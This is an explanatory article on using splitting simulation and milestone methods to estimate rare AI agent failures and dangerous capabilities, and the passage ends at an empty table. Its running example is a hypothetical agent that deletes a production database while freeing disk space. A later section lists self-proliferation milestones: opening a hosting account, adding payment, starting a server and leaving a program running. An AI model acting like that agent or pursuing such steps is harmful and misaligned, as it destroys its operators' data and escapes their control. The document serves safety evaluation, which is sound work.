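# Progress scores for estimating rare AI agent failures by splitting

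## How splitting uses a progress score

Splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of an event too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. A tester runs a system many times, keeps the runs that have come closest to the event, copies them and lets each copy continue independently. After a few rounds the event starts to occur, and the tester can use the counts from each round to estimate its probability in the original system. The method also suits AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. An agent will often act differently when given the same task twice, and some of its possible actions are both very unlikely and very harmful.

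A trajectory is one complete run of an agent, including every action, output and observation, and a prefix is an unfinished run. Failure is the rare event whose probability the tester wants to estimate. In a test for dangerous capabilities, failure means that the agent succeeds at the dangerous task. The tester needs a progress score, a number that measures how close a prefix is to failure, to choose which prefixes to copy. Simulation researchers also call this score an importance function or a reaction coordinate.

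*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) traces splitting to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and to nuclear physics, where researchers wanted to know how much radiation gets through a shield. The tester copies a trajectory once its score crosses a threshold, called a level. The tester can fix the levels beforehand or set them from the sample as the runs come in.

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to free disk space on a company's server. In almost every trajectory, the agent clears some caches and old logs, then stops. In one trajectory in a million, it deletes the production database, the live copy of the company's data. If the company ran the agent a hundred thousand times a day, it would lose a database about every ten days.

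### Counting failures directly

Naive Monte Carlo estimates that probability by running N independent trajectories and taking the fraction that fail. If the true probability is P, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by P) is about 1/√(NP), so it is small only when NP, the expected number of failures in the sample, is large.

With 10,000 runs of the disk-space agent, the expected number of failures is 0.01. In 99 out of 100 such batches, the tester sees no failures and reports a rate of zero. In the remaining batch, the tester usually sees one failure and reports a rate of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. To reduce the relative error to 10%, the tester needs 100 million runs, which cost ten million dollars at ten cents each.

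### One rare event as several common ones

Splitting gets around this by breaking the path to failure into stages. Write L1 for the event that a trajectory crosses the first level at some point, L2 for the event that it crosses the second, and so on up to Lm, where the last level is failure itself. A trajectory that has crossed a later level has also crossed all the earlier ones, so the following holds exactly:

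P(failure) = P(L1) × P(L2 | L1) × P(L3 | L2) × … × P(Lm | Lm−1)

Here P(L2 | L1) is the probability that a trajectory that has crossed the first level goes on to cross the second. The product may be one in a million even if every factor is at least one in ten, and a probability of one in ten is easy to estimate by counting.

For the disk-space agent, a tester might write a crude score from 0 to 6. The table lists the scoring rules and the counts from an invented run of 1,000 trajectories per stage.

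| Level | What the agent has done | Crossed, out of 1,000 | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed files outside its own workspace | 104 | 0.104 |
| 2 | Listed the directory that holds the database | 91 | 0.091 |
| 3 | Named that directory as something to remove | 118 | 0.118 |
| 4 | Obtained permission to write to it | 87 | 0.087 |
| 5 | Written a delete command that covers it | 102 | 0.102 |
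| 6 | Deleted the database | 96 | 0.096 |

In the first stage, the tester starts 1,000 trajectories from the operator's request and lets each one run until it crosses level 1 or finishes the job. Of these, 104 cross, so the estimate of P(L1) is 0.104. The tester discards the other 896 and makes 1,000 copies of the 104 saved prefixes, nine or ten of each. Each copy starts at the step where its parent first crossed level 1 and continues, with fresh randomness, until it crosses level 2 or finishes. Of these copies, 91 cross, so the next factor is 0.091, and the tester uses their prefixes to start the next stage. After six stages, the product of the factors is about 0.95 in a million.

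To copy an agent's prefix, the tester must reproduce the text along with the files on the server, the running processes and the state of every tool at the moment of crossing. This requires saving about a hundred complete sandboxes per stage. A tester could avoid holding them all at once by giving every survivor a fixed number of copies and following one line of descent at a time. L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer to fix the number of trajectories per stage, since a fixed number of copies is risky when nobody knows the right number. The work grows explosively if the number is too high, and hardly any trajectories reach the end if it is too low.

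### The size of the error

Each factor is a fraction estimated from N trajectories. If the true factor is p, its squared relative error is (1−p)/(Np), exactly as in naive Monte Carlo for an event of probability p. When the stages are independent and these errors are small, the squared relative errors of the factors nearly add up:

(relative error)² ≈ (1−p1)/(N p1) + (1−p2)/(N p2) + … + (1−pm)/(N pm)

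Take six levels with a factor of 0.1 each and N = 1,000. Every term is 0.9/100, or 0.009. The six together make 0.054, whose square root is 0.23, so the relative error is about 23%. (Keeping the small cross terms that the approximation drops raises it to 23.5%.)

The tester has used 6,000 runs, most of them starting partway through the task. With 6,000 runs, naive Monte Carlo would have a relative error of about 1,300%, and it would need about 18.5 million runs to reach 23%. Splitting's advantage grows as the event gets rarer. L'Ecuyer and colleagues work out a case with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, twenty levels and 1,000 trajectories per stage. The variance drops from 10⁻²³ under naive Monte Carlo to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴¹ under splitting. The relative error is still around 42%, but the event is far too rare to count directly.

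They also call this setting oversimplified. In practice the stages are not independent, because the copies in one stage descend from the survivors of the stage before. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, studied a related form of splitting that moves sample points between levels instead of continuing unfinished runs. They showed that, for large samples, a sum of this kind is a lower bound on the squared relative error. The error also includes terms that depend on how much the survivors of a level differ in their chances of reaching the final level.

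A single stage is enough to show why such differences matter. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese, in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, consider R saved prefixes with r copies of each. Let p be the average chance of reaching the next level, and let D be the variance of that chance from one saved prefix to another. The variance of the estimated factor is then

( p(1−p) + (r−1) D ) / (R r)

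Suppose 100 trajectories of the disk-space agent have listed the database directory, and the tester makes ten copies of each. If every trajectory has a 10% chance of reaching the next level, D is zero and the squared relative error is 0.009, as before. Now suppose that in ten of them the agent has mistaken the directory for old backups and is certain to reach the next level, while in the other ninety it has read a file marking the data as live and is certain to leave the directory alone. The average chance is still 10%, but D is now 0.09 and the squared relative error has risen tenfold, also to 0.09. All ten copies of a prefix now end the same way, so the thousand copies contain no more information than the hundred prefixes.

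The trouble in this example is that the score gives the same number to prefixes with very different prospects.

### The value function as the ideal score

A perfect score would be the value function, V, which gives the true probability that each prefix will end in failure. For the disk-space agent, V is one in a million at the start, zero once the agent has finished without harm, and one when the database is gone. Researchers who simulate molecules call this function the committor.

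If the tester places the levels on V, all the prefixes that enter at a given level have the same chance of ending in failure. D is then zero, and the outcome of a stage doesn't depend on which survivors start it. Garvels and colleagues prove this for two stages and extend it to any number by induction. Their rule is that the chance of reaching any later level should not depend on where a trajectory entered the current one. Any increasing function of V also satisfies this rule. A score can therefore be badly wrong about the probabilities and still be usable, provided that it puts the prefixes in the right order and the tester places the levels sensibly.

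An agent will only roughly satisfy the rule. One command can raise V from one in 100,000 to one in three, skipping several levels, so trajectories can reach the same level with different values of V even if the score is perfect.

In *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018) analysed a version of splitting that replaces only the lowest-scoring trajectory at each step. For large N, the squared relative error with the perfect score, V, is ln(1/P)/N, and no other score gives a smaller error. For a probability of one in a million and N = 1,000, the relative error is about 12%, and the run takes roughly 13,800 replacements. The worst possible score gives at most twice the variance of naive Monte Carlo with N trajectories. The theorem covers processes that move continuously, which an agent does not, so these figures are only a rough guide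 for agents.

The value of V at the first step is the probability that the tester wants to estimate, so anybody who knew V would not need splitting. Garvels and colleagues partly solved this problem for networks of queues by simulating the process backwards from the rare event, but testers have no ready way to run a language-model agent in reverse. They therefore use approximations, including hand-written rules like those in the table, grades from another language model, and learned estimates such as twist functions.

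A progress score is of little help when a failure happens without warning. Blanchet and Shi (2013), in *Efficient Splitting-Based Rare Event Simulation Algorithms for Heavy-Tailed Sums*, point to systems in which the rare event happens suddenly, so that beforehand any path could still lead to it and none looks closer than the rest. They designed a splitting algorithm for one such system, so the difficulty can sometimes be overcome. The disk-space agent could also fail suddenly, by mistyping a file path in a routine clean-up script. V would stay near one in a million until the agent wrote that line, so the earlier stages of splitting would have no useful basis for selecting some runs over others.

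### What the score may use, and when to read it

The theory of splitting concerns Markov chains, processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. An agent's next step depends on the original request, everything it has read since and the condition of the server. Its run is a Markov chain if the state is defined to include the whole history and anything in the environment that can still affect what happens. A score can then use any part of the prefix, including a warning that the agent read forty steps earlier.

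Splitting ranks a trajectory by the highest score it has reached, not by its final score. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) defines the ranking this way. If the score measures how close an agent currently is to deleting the database, it will fall when the agent opens the database directory and then goes back to clearing logs. That trajectory ends with a low score, but a copy restarted from its highest-scoring point might delete the database. Ranking by the highest score also keeps the product formula valid, because a trajectory that has crossed a level still counts as having crossed it if its score later falls.

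### Fixed and adaptive levels

With fixed levels, the tester chooses the thresholds before the first run. Bréhier (2015) notes in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* that, in the idealised case, the variance for a given number of levels is smallest when all the factors are equal. L'Ecuyer and colleagues also balance accuracy against work, and under their simplified assumptions the best factor is e⁻², or about 0.135. For a probability of one in a million that means seven levels, so the six in the example are close to the best choice. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which thresholds will produce equal factors. If the tester sets one too high, a stage may have no survivors, which makes the estimate zero.

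With adaptive levels, the tester doesn't have to guess where to put the levels in advance. The tester runs all N trajectories to the end, sorts them by the highest score each has reached, and sets the level at, say, the 900th lowest score out of 1,000. The tester then discards each trajectory at or below the level and replaces it with a copy of one above it, restarted from the point where that one first exceeded the level. The tester multiplies the running estimate by the fraction of trajectories kept, here 0.1, and repeats the procedure until the level passes the last threshold. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large samples, this method is as precise as using fixed levels in the best positions.

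Ties will be common if the score is a whole number from 1 to 10, and Bréhier and colleagues showed that handling them carelessly biases the estimate. If 960 trajectories score at or below the level instead of 900, the tester must discard all 960 and multiply by 0.04, the fraction that remains. If every trajectory ties below the last threshold, none are left to copy, and the procedure stops with an estimate of zero.

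An agent may also be incapable of the failure being estimated. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues faced the same problem in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which uses adaptive splitting to estimate how often a neural network violates a required property. Their cases were single inputs, such as slightly altered images, rather than agent trajectories. If the true probability is zero, their algorithm would keep finding higher levels without ever reaching a violation, so they stop it once the running estimate falls below a preset floor and report zero.

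### Two conditions for an unbiased estimate

An estimate is unbiased if its average over infinitely many repetitions equals the true probability. Bréhier and colleagues proved that adaptive splitting has this property for any score and any number of trajectories. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a shorter proof for fixed levels. Both results depend on two conditions that are easy to violate when testing agents.

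The score must place every failure beyond the last level. The simplest way to ensure this is to give any trajectory that ends in failure the top score, regardless of its earlier steps. A disk-space agent that destroys the database without ever listing its directory then counts as having crossed all six levels at once, and the tester keeps that trajectory. If the tester instead requires each milestone in turn, the trajectory is dropped at level 2, and more runs will not correct the omission. Trajectories beyond the last level don't all have to be failures, because the tester can multiply the result by the fraction that failed.

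The other condition is that copies must continue under the unmodified agent. They need the same model, instructions, tools and sampling settings as the original, but new random numbers, since copies with the same random seed would all follow the same trajectory. Each copy also needs its own sandbox so that a deletion in one doesn't affect the others. A hint that steers the copies towards the database would produce more failures, but they would be the failures of a different agent. Importance sampling, the main alternative to splitting, deliberately changes the probabilities and corrects for this with weights, which requires knowing how much each step's probability has changed. Plain splitting only requires saving a prefix and continuing from it.

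The value function V shows where the proof uses each condition. After each stage, consider the product of the factors estimated so far, multiplied by the average of V over the current copies. This quantity equals P at the start. Copying the survivors evenly doesn't change it, on average over the random draws. Running a copy further under the unmodified agent doesn't change it on average either, because a prefix's chance of failure is the average of its chances one step later. Discarding the trajectories that ended below the next level also leaves it unchanged, provided that none of them has failed, since V is then zero for all of them. At the end, V is one for every trajectory that has failed, and the quantity equals the estimate, so the estimate's average is P.

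This argument doesn't use the score, so even a poor score leaves the estimate unbiased. But that is a weak guarantee, because naive Monte Carlo with 10,000 runs of the disk-space agent is also unbiased, and it returns zero 99 times out of 100.

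## Two routes to failure, one of them invisible to the score

The six levels in the disk-space example describe one way of losing the database, in which the agent finds the directory, decides to remove it and gets permission. The agent could also lose the database by writing a clean-up script that deletes everything inside a folder and reads the folder's name from a variable. If the variable is empty when the script runs, the script deletes everything on the disk, including the database. An agent that fails this way never lists a file outside its workspace, and its script doesn't contain the database's path, so its score stays at zero until the data are gone.

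A route is one way a failure can happen. Suppose the visible route has a probability of 0.1 at each of the six levels, which gives it an overall probability of 0.000001. Suppose also that the script route has a probability of 0.000009 and occurs only in trajectories that never cross level 1. The true probability of failure is then 0.00001, and nine in ten failures come from the script route.

### Failures that the estimator cannot count

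In the six-stage procedure, a tester who checks the database only in the last stage will unknowingly discard any script failure that occurs in the first stage. With 1,000 trajectories per stage, the estimate is about 0.000001, with a reported relative error of about 23%. The true value is ten times as high, which is 38 reported standard errors above the estimate.

This is exclusion bias, the error from failures that the estimator cannot count because they skip a required level. Running more trajectories reduces the reported error but not the bias. With a million trajectories per stage, the reported error is 0.7%, but the estimate is still 0.000001.

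Bréhier and colleagues got an equally confident wrong answer another way, by deliberately mishandling ties in a one-dimensional test problem. The true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over six million runs, the faulty version averaged 1.40 × 10⁻¹², with a 95% interval of about ±0.05 × 10⁻¹². The interval correctly described the spread of the runs, but its centre was about 86 times too low.

Exclusion bias violates the condition that every failure must lie beyond the last level. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, go further and design scores for which a trajectory crosses the last level exactly when the rare event occurs. They consider events such as a fluctuating quantity being above a threshold at a fixed end time. If the score is the quantity's current value, every trajectory may exceed the threshold early and then fall back,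 so splitting returns zero for an event that can happen. With their scores, a splitting run that gets past the last level cannot return zero. This removes an obvious kind of failure, but an estimate well above zero can still leave out most of the probability.

### Failures that almost never turn up

The disk-space tester can remove the exclusion bias by checking the database at the end of every trajectory, including the discarded ones. Bréhier and colleagues' general estimator allows this. Each discarded trajectory keeps the weight it had when it was discarded (1/N in the first stage), and the estimate is the total weight of the trajectories that failed. Giving every failed trajectory the top score has the same effect on average.

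The estimate is now unbiased, but the first stage still has only 1,000 trajectories, and a script failure has probability 0.000009. About 99.1% of runs contain no script failure and, as before, give an estimate near 0.000001, which is ten times too low. About 0.9% of runs contain one, which adds 0.001 to the estimate and makes it about a hundred times too high. The average over all runs is 0.00001, but hardly any single run gives a figure close to that.

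The relative standard deviation is about 950%, barely better than the 1,000% that naive Monte Carlo would have with 1,000 trajectories. Splitting started 6,000 trajectories, however, and naive Monte Carlo with 6,000 complete runs would have a relative error of about 410%. This second comparison is somewhat unfair to splitting, because its later trajectories start partway through the task and take less compute. Splitting did poorly because all the effort after the first stage went into measuring a tenth of the failure probability very precisely.

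Simulation researchers call this apparent bias. The estimator is right on average over infinitely many runs but too low in almost every run of practical length. The term seems to come from work on queues. Bréhier and colleagues' reference for it is *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998), by Glasserman, Heidelberger, Shahabuddin and Zajic. Garvels and colleagues credit Glasserman's group with proving that, in certain cases, the obvious score shows apparent bias with high probability.

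Apparent bias and exclusion bias usually produce the same estimate, but running more trajectories reduces only apparent bias. With a million trajectories in the first stage, the tester who counts every failure can expect nine from the script, and the relative error drops to about 30%, while the tester who requires each milestone will still count none of the script's failures.

A mild apparent bias occurs even with a perfect score and no hidden route. Bréhier and colleagues cite a result that the ratio of the estimate to the true probability P follows a log-normal distribution in the idealised case where the number of trajectories N is large but the event is rarer still. The distribution's long upper tail pulls the average above the median. The median estimate is exp(−σ²/2) times P, where σ² = ln(1/P)/N. For a probability of one in a million and N = 1,000, the median estimate is too low by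 0.7%, which hardly matters. With N = 10, it would be too low by about half, if the formula still holds for so few trajectories.

### Why the error bar stays small

The usual error formula uses only N and the estimated factors. The script route never crosses a level, so it adds nothing to those factors, and the formula gives an error of 23% whether the route's probability is zero or nine in a million.

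Repeating the whole procedure several times and measuring the spread of the results is sounder, since it doesn't assume that the stages are independent. But it also misses script failures until one of the repetitions happens to contain one. If the tester repeats the procedure 20 times, there is an 83% chance that none of the repetitions includes a script failure. In that case, they all give estimates of roughly 0.000001, and their average has a standard error of about 5%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one script failure would take about 333 repetitions, or two million trajectories.

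The error formula is also misleading when a run happens to find a script failure. Suppose one occurs in the first stage and the tester gives it the top score. It joins about 100 other survivors and gets about ten copies. All ten have already failed, so they count as crossing every later level, and their share of the population grows at each stage. By the last stage, about 990 of the 1,000 trajectories are copies of that one failure. The six factors are roughly 0.10, 0.11, 0.18, 0.55, 0.92 and 0.99. Their product is 0.001, and the error formula gives 15%. The run has overestimated the probability a hundredfold because of one trajectory, yet its estimated error is smaller than in the runs that missed the script.

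A tester who sees 99 results near 0.000001 and one near 0.001 might also drop the outlier as a malfunction. The average of the remaining results would look precise but be ten times too low. Keeping the outlier gives an average of 0.000011, which is close to the truth, though its standard error is about as large as the average.

### A queue that fills from behind

Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) give an early example of this fault in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*. They simulated two queues in a row, where jobs finish service at the first and then join the second. The goal was to estimate the probability that, starting from an empty system, the second queue grows to some large length before the system empties again. They used the obvious score, the number of jobs in the second queue, placed a level at every second job, and made four copies of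 a run at each crossing. They could also calculate the true probabilities numerically.

| Load on first queue | Load on second queue | Target length | True probability | Estimate | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 20 | 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | ±2.4% |
| 25% | 50% | 60 | 1.16 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁸ | ±9% |
| 25% | 50% | 100 | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.73 × 10⁻³¹ | ±20% |
| 75% | 50% | 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | ±3.9% |
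| 75% | 50% | 60 | 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻¹⁹ | ±73% |
| 75% | 50% | 100 | 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.85 × 10⁻³² | ±188% |

The score works when the second queue is the bottleneck, because the first queue then stays short and the second contains nearly all the relevant information. When the first queue is the bottleneck, earlier theoretical work strongly suggested that overflow usually happens in two steps. The first queue grows very long, then drains into the second faster than the second can serve. A trajectory with a very long first queue and an empty second one has therefore made a lot of progress toward overflow, but its score is zero. Most trajectories that reach the halfway level have an almost empty first queue, whereas those that go on to overflow tend to have a long one. As a result, splitting starts most of its copies from states unlike those that usually lead to overflow.

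At a target length of 100, the estimate is too low by a factor of 40. The reported error of 188% is a warning, but it is far too small, since even the upper end of that margin is too low by a factor of 14. At a target length of 20, the same score gives an accurate estimate, so a tester who checked it on an event common enough to count directly would have found nothing wrong.

*On efficiency of multilevel splitting* describes a later, better scheme for problems like this one, which stays efficient as the event becomes rarer. The scheme relies on a large-deviations analysis, a calculation of the most likely way for the event to happen. Testers have no comparable calculation for a language-model agent.

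### Two channels between two valleys

Bréhier and colleagues' own experiments show how little their unbiasedness theorem guarantees when there are two routes. Their main example is a particle on a two-dimensional landscape. It slides downhill while random kicks push it about, and the height of the landscape at the point (x, y) is

E(x, y) = 0.2x⁴ + 0.2(y − 1/3)⁴ + 3exp(−x² − (y − 1/3)²) − 3exp(−x² − (y − 5/3)²) − 5exp(−(x − 1)² − y²) − 5exp(−(x + 1)² − y²)

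The last two terms create deep valleys near (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the first exponential creates a hill between them. The particle starts at (−0.9, 0), just outside the left valley. The rare event occurs when it gets within 0.05 of the bottom of the right valley before it gets that close to the bottom of the left one. It can take a lower channel, over a pass near (0, −0.5), or an upper channel, through a shallow third valley near (0, 1.5).

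They compared three scores: the distance from the left valley, the closeness to the right valley, and the horizontal position x. Each splitting run used 100 trajectories and replaced the lowest-scoring one at each step. They did up to six million independent runs at each of three temperatures, expressed as inverse temperature β. A higher β means weaker kicks and a rarer event. The next table separates the estimates for two of the scores by channel, in units of 10⁻¹¹, with 95% intervals.

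| β | Runs | Score | Lower channel | Upper channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.67 | 2 million | Distance from start | 52 ± 2.6 | 120 ± 2.2 |
| 8.67 | 2 million | Horizontal position | 54 ± 2.5 | 190 ± 175 |
| 9.33 | 4 million | Distance from start | 9.1 ± 0.5 | 23 ± 0.4 |
| 9.33 | 4 million | Horizontal position | 8.3 ± 0.4 | 52 ± 39 |
| 10 | 6 million | Distance from start | 1.6 ± 0.15 | 4.6 ± 0.09 |
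| 10 | 6 million | Horizontal position | 1.8 ± 0.11 | 5.0 ± 3.5 |

The two scores give similar values for the lower channel, with similar precision. For the upper channel, which accounts for about three quarters of the probability at β = 10, the interval with the horizontal score is nearly 40 times as wide as with the other score. The values agree within these intervals, as expected from the unbiasedness theorem, but only after millions of runs.

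The width comes from a few runs with very large estimates. At β = 10 with the horizontal score, 99% of the runs with a non-zero estimate reached the right valley by the lower channel alone, and their estimates averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. Only about 0.04% used the upper channel alone, and their estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times the true value. A tester who did 1,000 runs would have roughly a two-in-three chance of getting none of these upper-channel runs. The disk-space example has the same pattern with less extreme numbers.

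The 100 largest estimates out of six million made up about three quarters of the average with the horizontal score, about nine tenths with closeness to the right valley, and only about a tenth with distance from the start. With distance from the start, the runs also divided almost evenly between the two channels. At β = 13, the intervals for the three scores did not overlap even with six million runs. Bréhier and colleagues say that the measured variance falls far below the real variance when there are too few runs, and that nobody can tell beforehand how many will be enough.

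The geometry suggests why the horizontal score does badly. To enter the upper channel, the particle must first climb over a pass near (−0.6, 1.1). This is the hardest part of the journey, but it moves the particle only slightly to the right, to a horizontal score of −0.6. The particle can reach the same score much more easily by moving a little way up the side of the left valley, and trajectories that do this soon crowd out the few that have crossed the pass. Both passes are between 1.1 and 1.2 from the bottom of the left valley, so the distance score is about the same for a trajectory that has crossed either one.

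Once a route has died out, later copying cannot bring it back, because real splitting draws its replacements from the surviving trajectories. Bréhier and colleagues show a run at a higher temperature, with 20 trajectories and the horizontal score, in which all the final trajectories descend from just two ancestors. Even with 100 trajectories and the better score, at most 3% of the successful runs used both channels. Bréhier's idealised analysis avoids this problem by replacing each discarded trajectory with a fresh draw from all those that could lie above the current level. The chance of an estimation error of any given size then falls exponentially as the number of trajectories grows.

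Although the distance score was the better of the two, 38% of its runs at β = 10 returned zero, compared with 8% for the horizontal score. A tester who chose between the scores by how often they produced a nonzero estimate would therefore choose the wrong one. Many trajectories got stuck in the shallow valley in the upper channel, where the distance score is 1.83, very close to the last level at 1.9, and then drifted back to the start.

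### When a second route does no harm

Bréhier and colleagues used a second landscape to find out whether the trouble came from the two routes or simply from the rarity of the event. Its height is

E(x, y) = γ(x − y)² + ½(V(x) + V(y)), where V(z) = z⁴/4 − z²/2

Here V is a curve with two dips, not the value function. The particle starts near the valley at (−1, −1), and the target is the valley at (1, 1). If γ is above 1/8, there is a single pass at (0, 0). Below 1/8, that point becomes a hilltop with a pass on either side. x is greater than y at one pass and less than y at the other. The experiments used the same three scores as before, plus the average of x and y.

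With γ = 1 and one pass, all four scores produced similar fluctuations, and where the probability was high enough, the estimates also matched a direct count over 600 million trajectories. With γ = 0.1 and two passes, the horizontal score fluctuated far more than the others, whether each run had 10, 100 or 1,000 trajectories. The estimated probability was about the same in both cases, so rarity alone could not explain the difference. The horizontal score gives higher values to the route on which x moves first, while the other three treat x and y alike and so score both routes equally.

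*Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (Rolland and Simonnet, 2014) supports the same conclusion with a case where the score favours neither route. The score is horizontal position, and the landscape's two passes are mirror images above and below the x-axis. The variance rose slowly as the event became rarer, and accuracy did not drop suddenly. Having two routes is therefore harmless in itself, as long as similar stages of each route get similar scores.

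### More trajectories or a better score

Rolland and Simonnet also studied the three-valley landscape. (Their printed formula squares the term in y − 1/3 that Bréhier and colleagues raise to the fourth power.) They used a linear score, (x + 1)/2, and a "norm" score, ½√((x + 1)² + y²/2), which also increases with vertical distance from y = 0. Since the problem has only two dimensions, they could compute the value function numerically on a grid and use it as a third score.

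The upper channel has a lower barrier than the lower channel (2.32 versus 2.6 units of height), but it is longer. At high temperature, most successful trajectories take the short lower channel. At lower temperatures, above about β = 5, most take the upper one. With the linear score, splitting found both channels at high temperature. At β = 10 it typically lost the upper channel, which should have carried most of the successful trajectories, even with 20,000 trajectories per run instead of the 100 that Bréhier and colleagues used. With the norm score, splitting found the upper channel but suppressed the lower one, and it kept both only with the value function.

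The size of the error fits this account. Barriers of 2.32 and 2.6 give probabilities that shrink roughly as exp(−2.32β) and exp(−2.6β), so an estimate that leaves out the upper channel should fall below the true probability by a factor that grows as exp(0.28β). Rolland and Simonnet measured a growth rate of about 0.25, and the estimates ended up wrong by a factor of more than ten. Raising N to 50,000 did not close the gap. They measured the gap by averaging the number of replacement steps, which approximates the logarithm of the estimate. A few very large estimates barely change an average of logarithms, so their figure describes a typical run and doesn't contradict the theorem that the plain average of the estimates is correct. They also mention rare runs with the linear score that looked much like runs with the better scores.

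Larger populations did help in estimating another quantity, the average duration of a successful trajectory. This should grow exponentially with β, because a particle in the upper channel first has to escape from the shallow valley. With the linear score, the measured duration initially grew as expected, then levelled off and fell towards the much shorter time needed for the lower channel. With more trajectories, the levelling off began at a higher β. Rolland and Simonnet concluded from a simplified three-state model that N would have to grow exponentially with β to keep the same precision, so for any feasible N there is a temperature at which the linear score loses the upper channel.

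Small trials could also have misled them about which score was better. With 100 trajectories at β = 5, the number of replacement steps varied more under the norm score than under the linear one. The norm score improved quickly as the number of trajectories increased, but the linear score did not.

### The share of each route from level to level

Bréhier and colleagues use these results to propose a criterion for choosing a score. Among the trajectories that reach a given level, the proportion taking each route should not change much from one level to the next. A score close to the value function is a good candidate.

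The disk-space score fails this test badly. If every failed trajectory receives the top score, the script route makes up the following share of the trajectories that reach each level.

| Level reached | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the script route | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% |

The first stage leaves about 100 survivors. If 0.009% of them should come from the script, the expected number is about 0.01, so most runs will have none. The script should account for nine in ten trajectories by the last level, but a run with no script trajectories after the first stage cannot produce any later by copying.

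The tester could reduce the error by giving the script route some credit earlier. Suppose that three trajectories in 1,000 contain a script with an unchecked variable for the folder name, and that the variable is empty in three of every 1,000 of these. Once the agent has written such a script, the trajectory has a 0.3% chance of ending in failure. This is between the 0.1% chance after level 3 on the visible route and the 1% chance after level 4, so the tester could count the script as level 3. The first stage would then produce about three prefixes with such a script in a typical run, splitting would copy them, and the relative error would fall from about 950% to somewhat under 100%. However, to add that rule, the tester must already know that a clean-up script can destroy the database.

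## Hand-built milestones in dangerous-capability tests

Testers may wait a very long time to see whether an agent can carry out a dangerous task. They can instead write down the steps of the task and test each one separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this into a procedure, the milestone method, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). A milestone is a hand-written intermediate step that the tester assumes the agent must pass through. The tester estimates how often the agent gets through each milestone and multiplies the estimates. Phuong and colleagues applied the method to self-proliferation, which includes tasks such as an agent acquiring resources or setting up its own computers.

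### The milestone method

Suppose the task is to get a program running on an outside server. A tester might write these four milestones:

1. Open an account with a hosting company.
2. Add a working means of payment.
3. Start a server and log in to it.
4. Leave a program running there that answers requests.

For each milestone, the tester prepares the state that the agent would be in if it had completed the earlier ones. For milestone 3, that means an account with payment already set up and a written record of how it got there. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, call the human-written version of these earlier steps a "golden" solution. The tester runs the agent several times from each prepared state and counts how often it passes the next milestone. With M1 to Mn for the milestones, the estimate is

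P(completion) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

This is the product formula of splitting, with the milestones as fixed levels. The main difference is that splitting starts each stage from prefixes the agent produced itself, so it stops if the agent never passes the first level. With prepared states, the tester can measure milestone 3 even if the agent has never opened an account.

Phuong and colleagues treat the success rate of each step as unknown, rather than simply multiplying the observed fractions. They begin with a uniform prior, which gives every rate between 0 and 1 equal weight. After s successes in n runs, the average of the updated distribution is (s + 1)/(n + 2). They multiply the unknown rates of all the steps to get a distribution for the success rate of the whole task, and report its 97.5th percentile. Højmark and colleagues note that setting the parameters of the prior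 to zero makes the average for the whole task equal to the product of the observed fractions.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the original results, for a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues divided the task into four milestones and ran each agent ten times on each milestone. Agents built on Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs. This gives an average estimated success rate of 1/12 for each milestone, and the product of the four averages is one in 20,736. The reported upper limit was below one in 2,700.

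If an agent had instead attempted the whole task forty times without success, the same kind of prior would give an upper limit of 8.6%, or about one in 12. The milestones therefore tighten the limit more than 200-fold. Adding a fifth milestone with ten more unsuccessful runs would divide the average by another 12. These gains are legitimate if the agent has to pass every milestone. If it can skip one, the tester will get the same low number even though that number is wrong.

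### Ten tasks graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten harmless tasks that agents complete often enough for successes to be counted. Four of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The agents used GPT-4o or, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo, and could work in a terminal and run Python code. In one task, the agent followed a trail of folders in which each text file held a puzzle leading to the next. The simplest task, with eight milestones, was to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result. The researchers picked tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should favour the method.

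The agent was instructed to submit an answer at each milestone, and a correct answer counted as passing it. For each task, Højmark and colleagues did 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. They started each later run from a randomly chosen earlier run that had passed the previous milestone, keeping its text and remaining message count, instead of writing golden solutions. Their version is therefore ordinary splitting with fixed levels. It tests the assumption that the milestones are necessary, separately from any error that prepared states might add.

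They graded the complete runs twice. Under strict grading, a run counted only if the agent submitted every milestone value correctly and in order, followed by the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. The table lists the results from the largest difference between the two gradings to the smallest. The upper limit is the 97.5% limit of the milestone estimate.

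| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Strict grading | Outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
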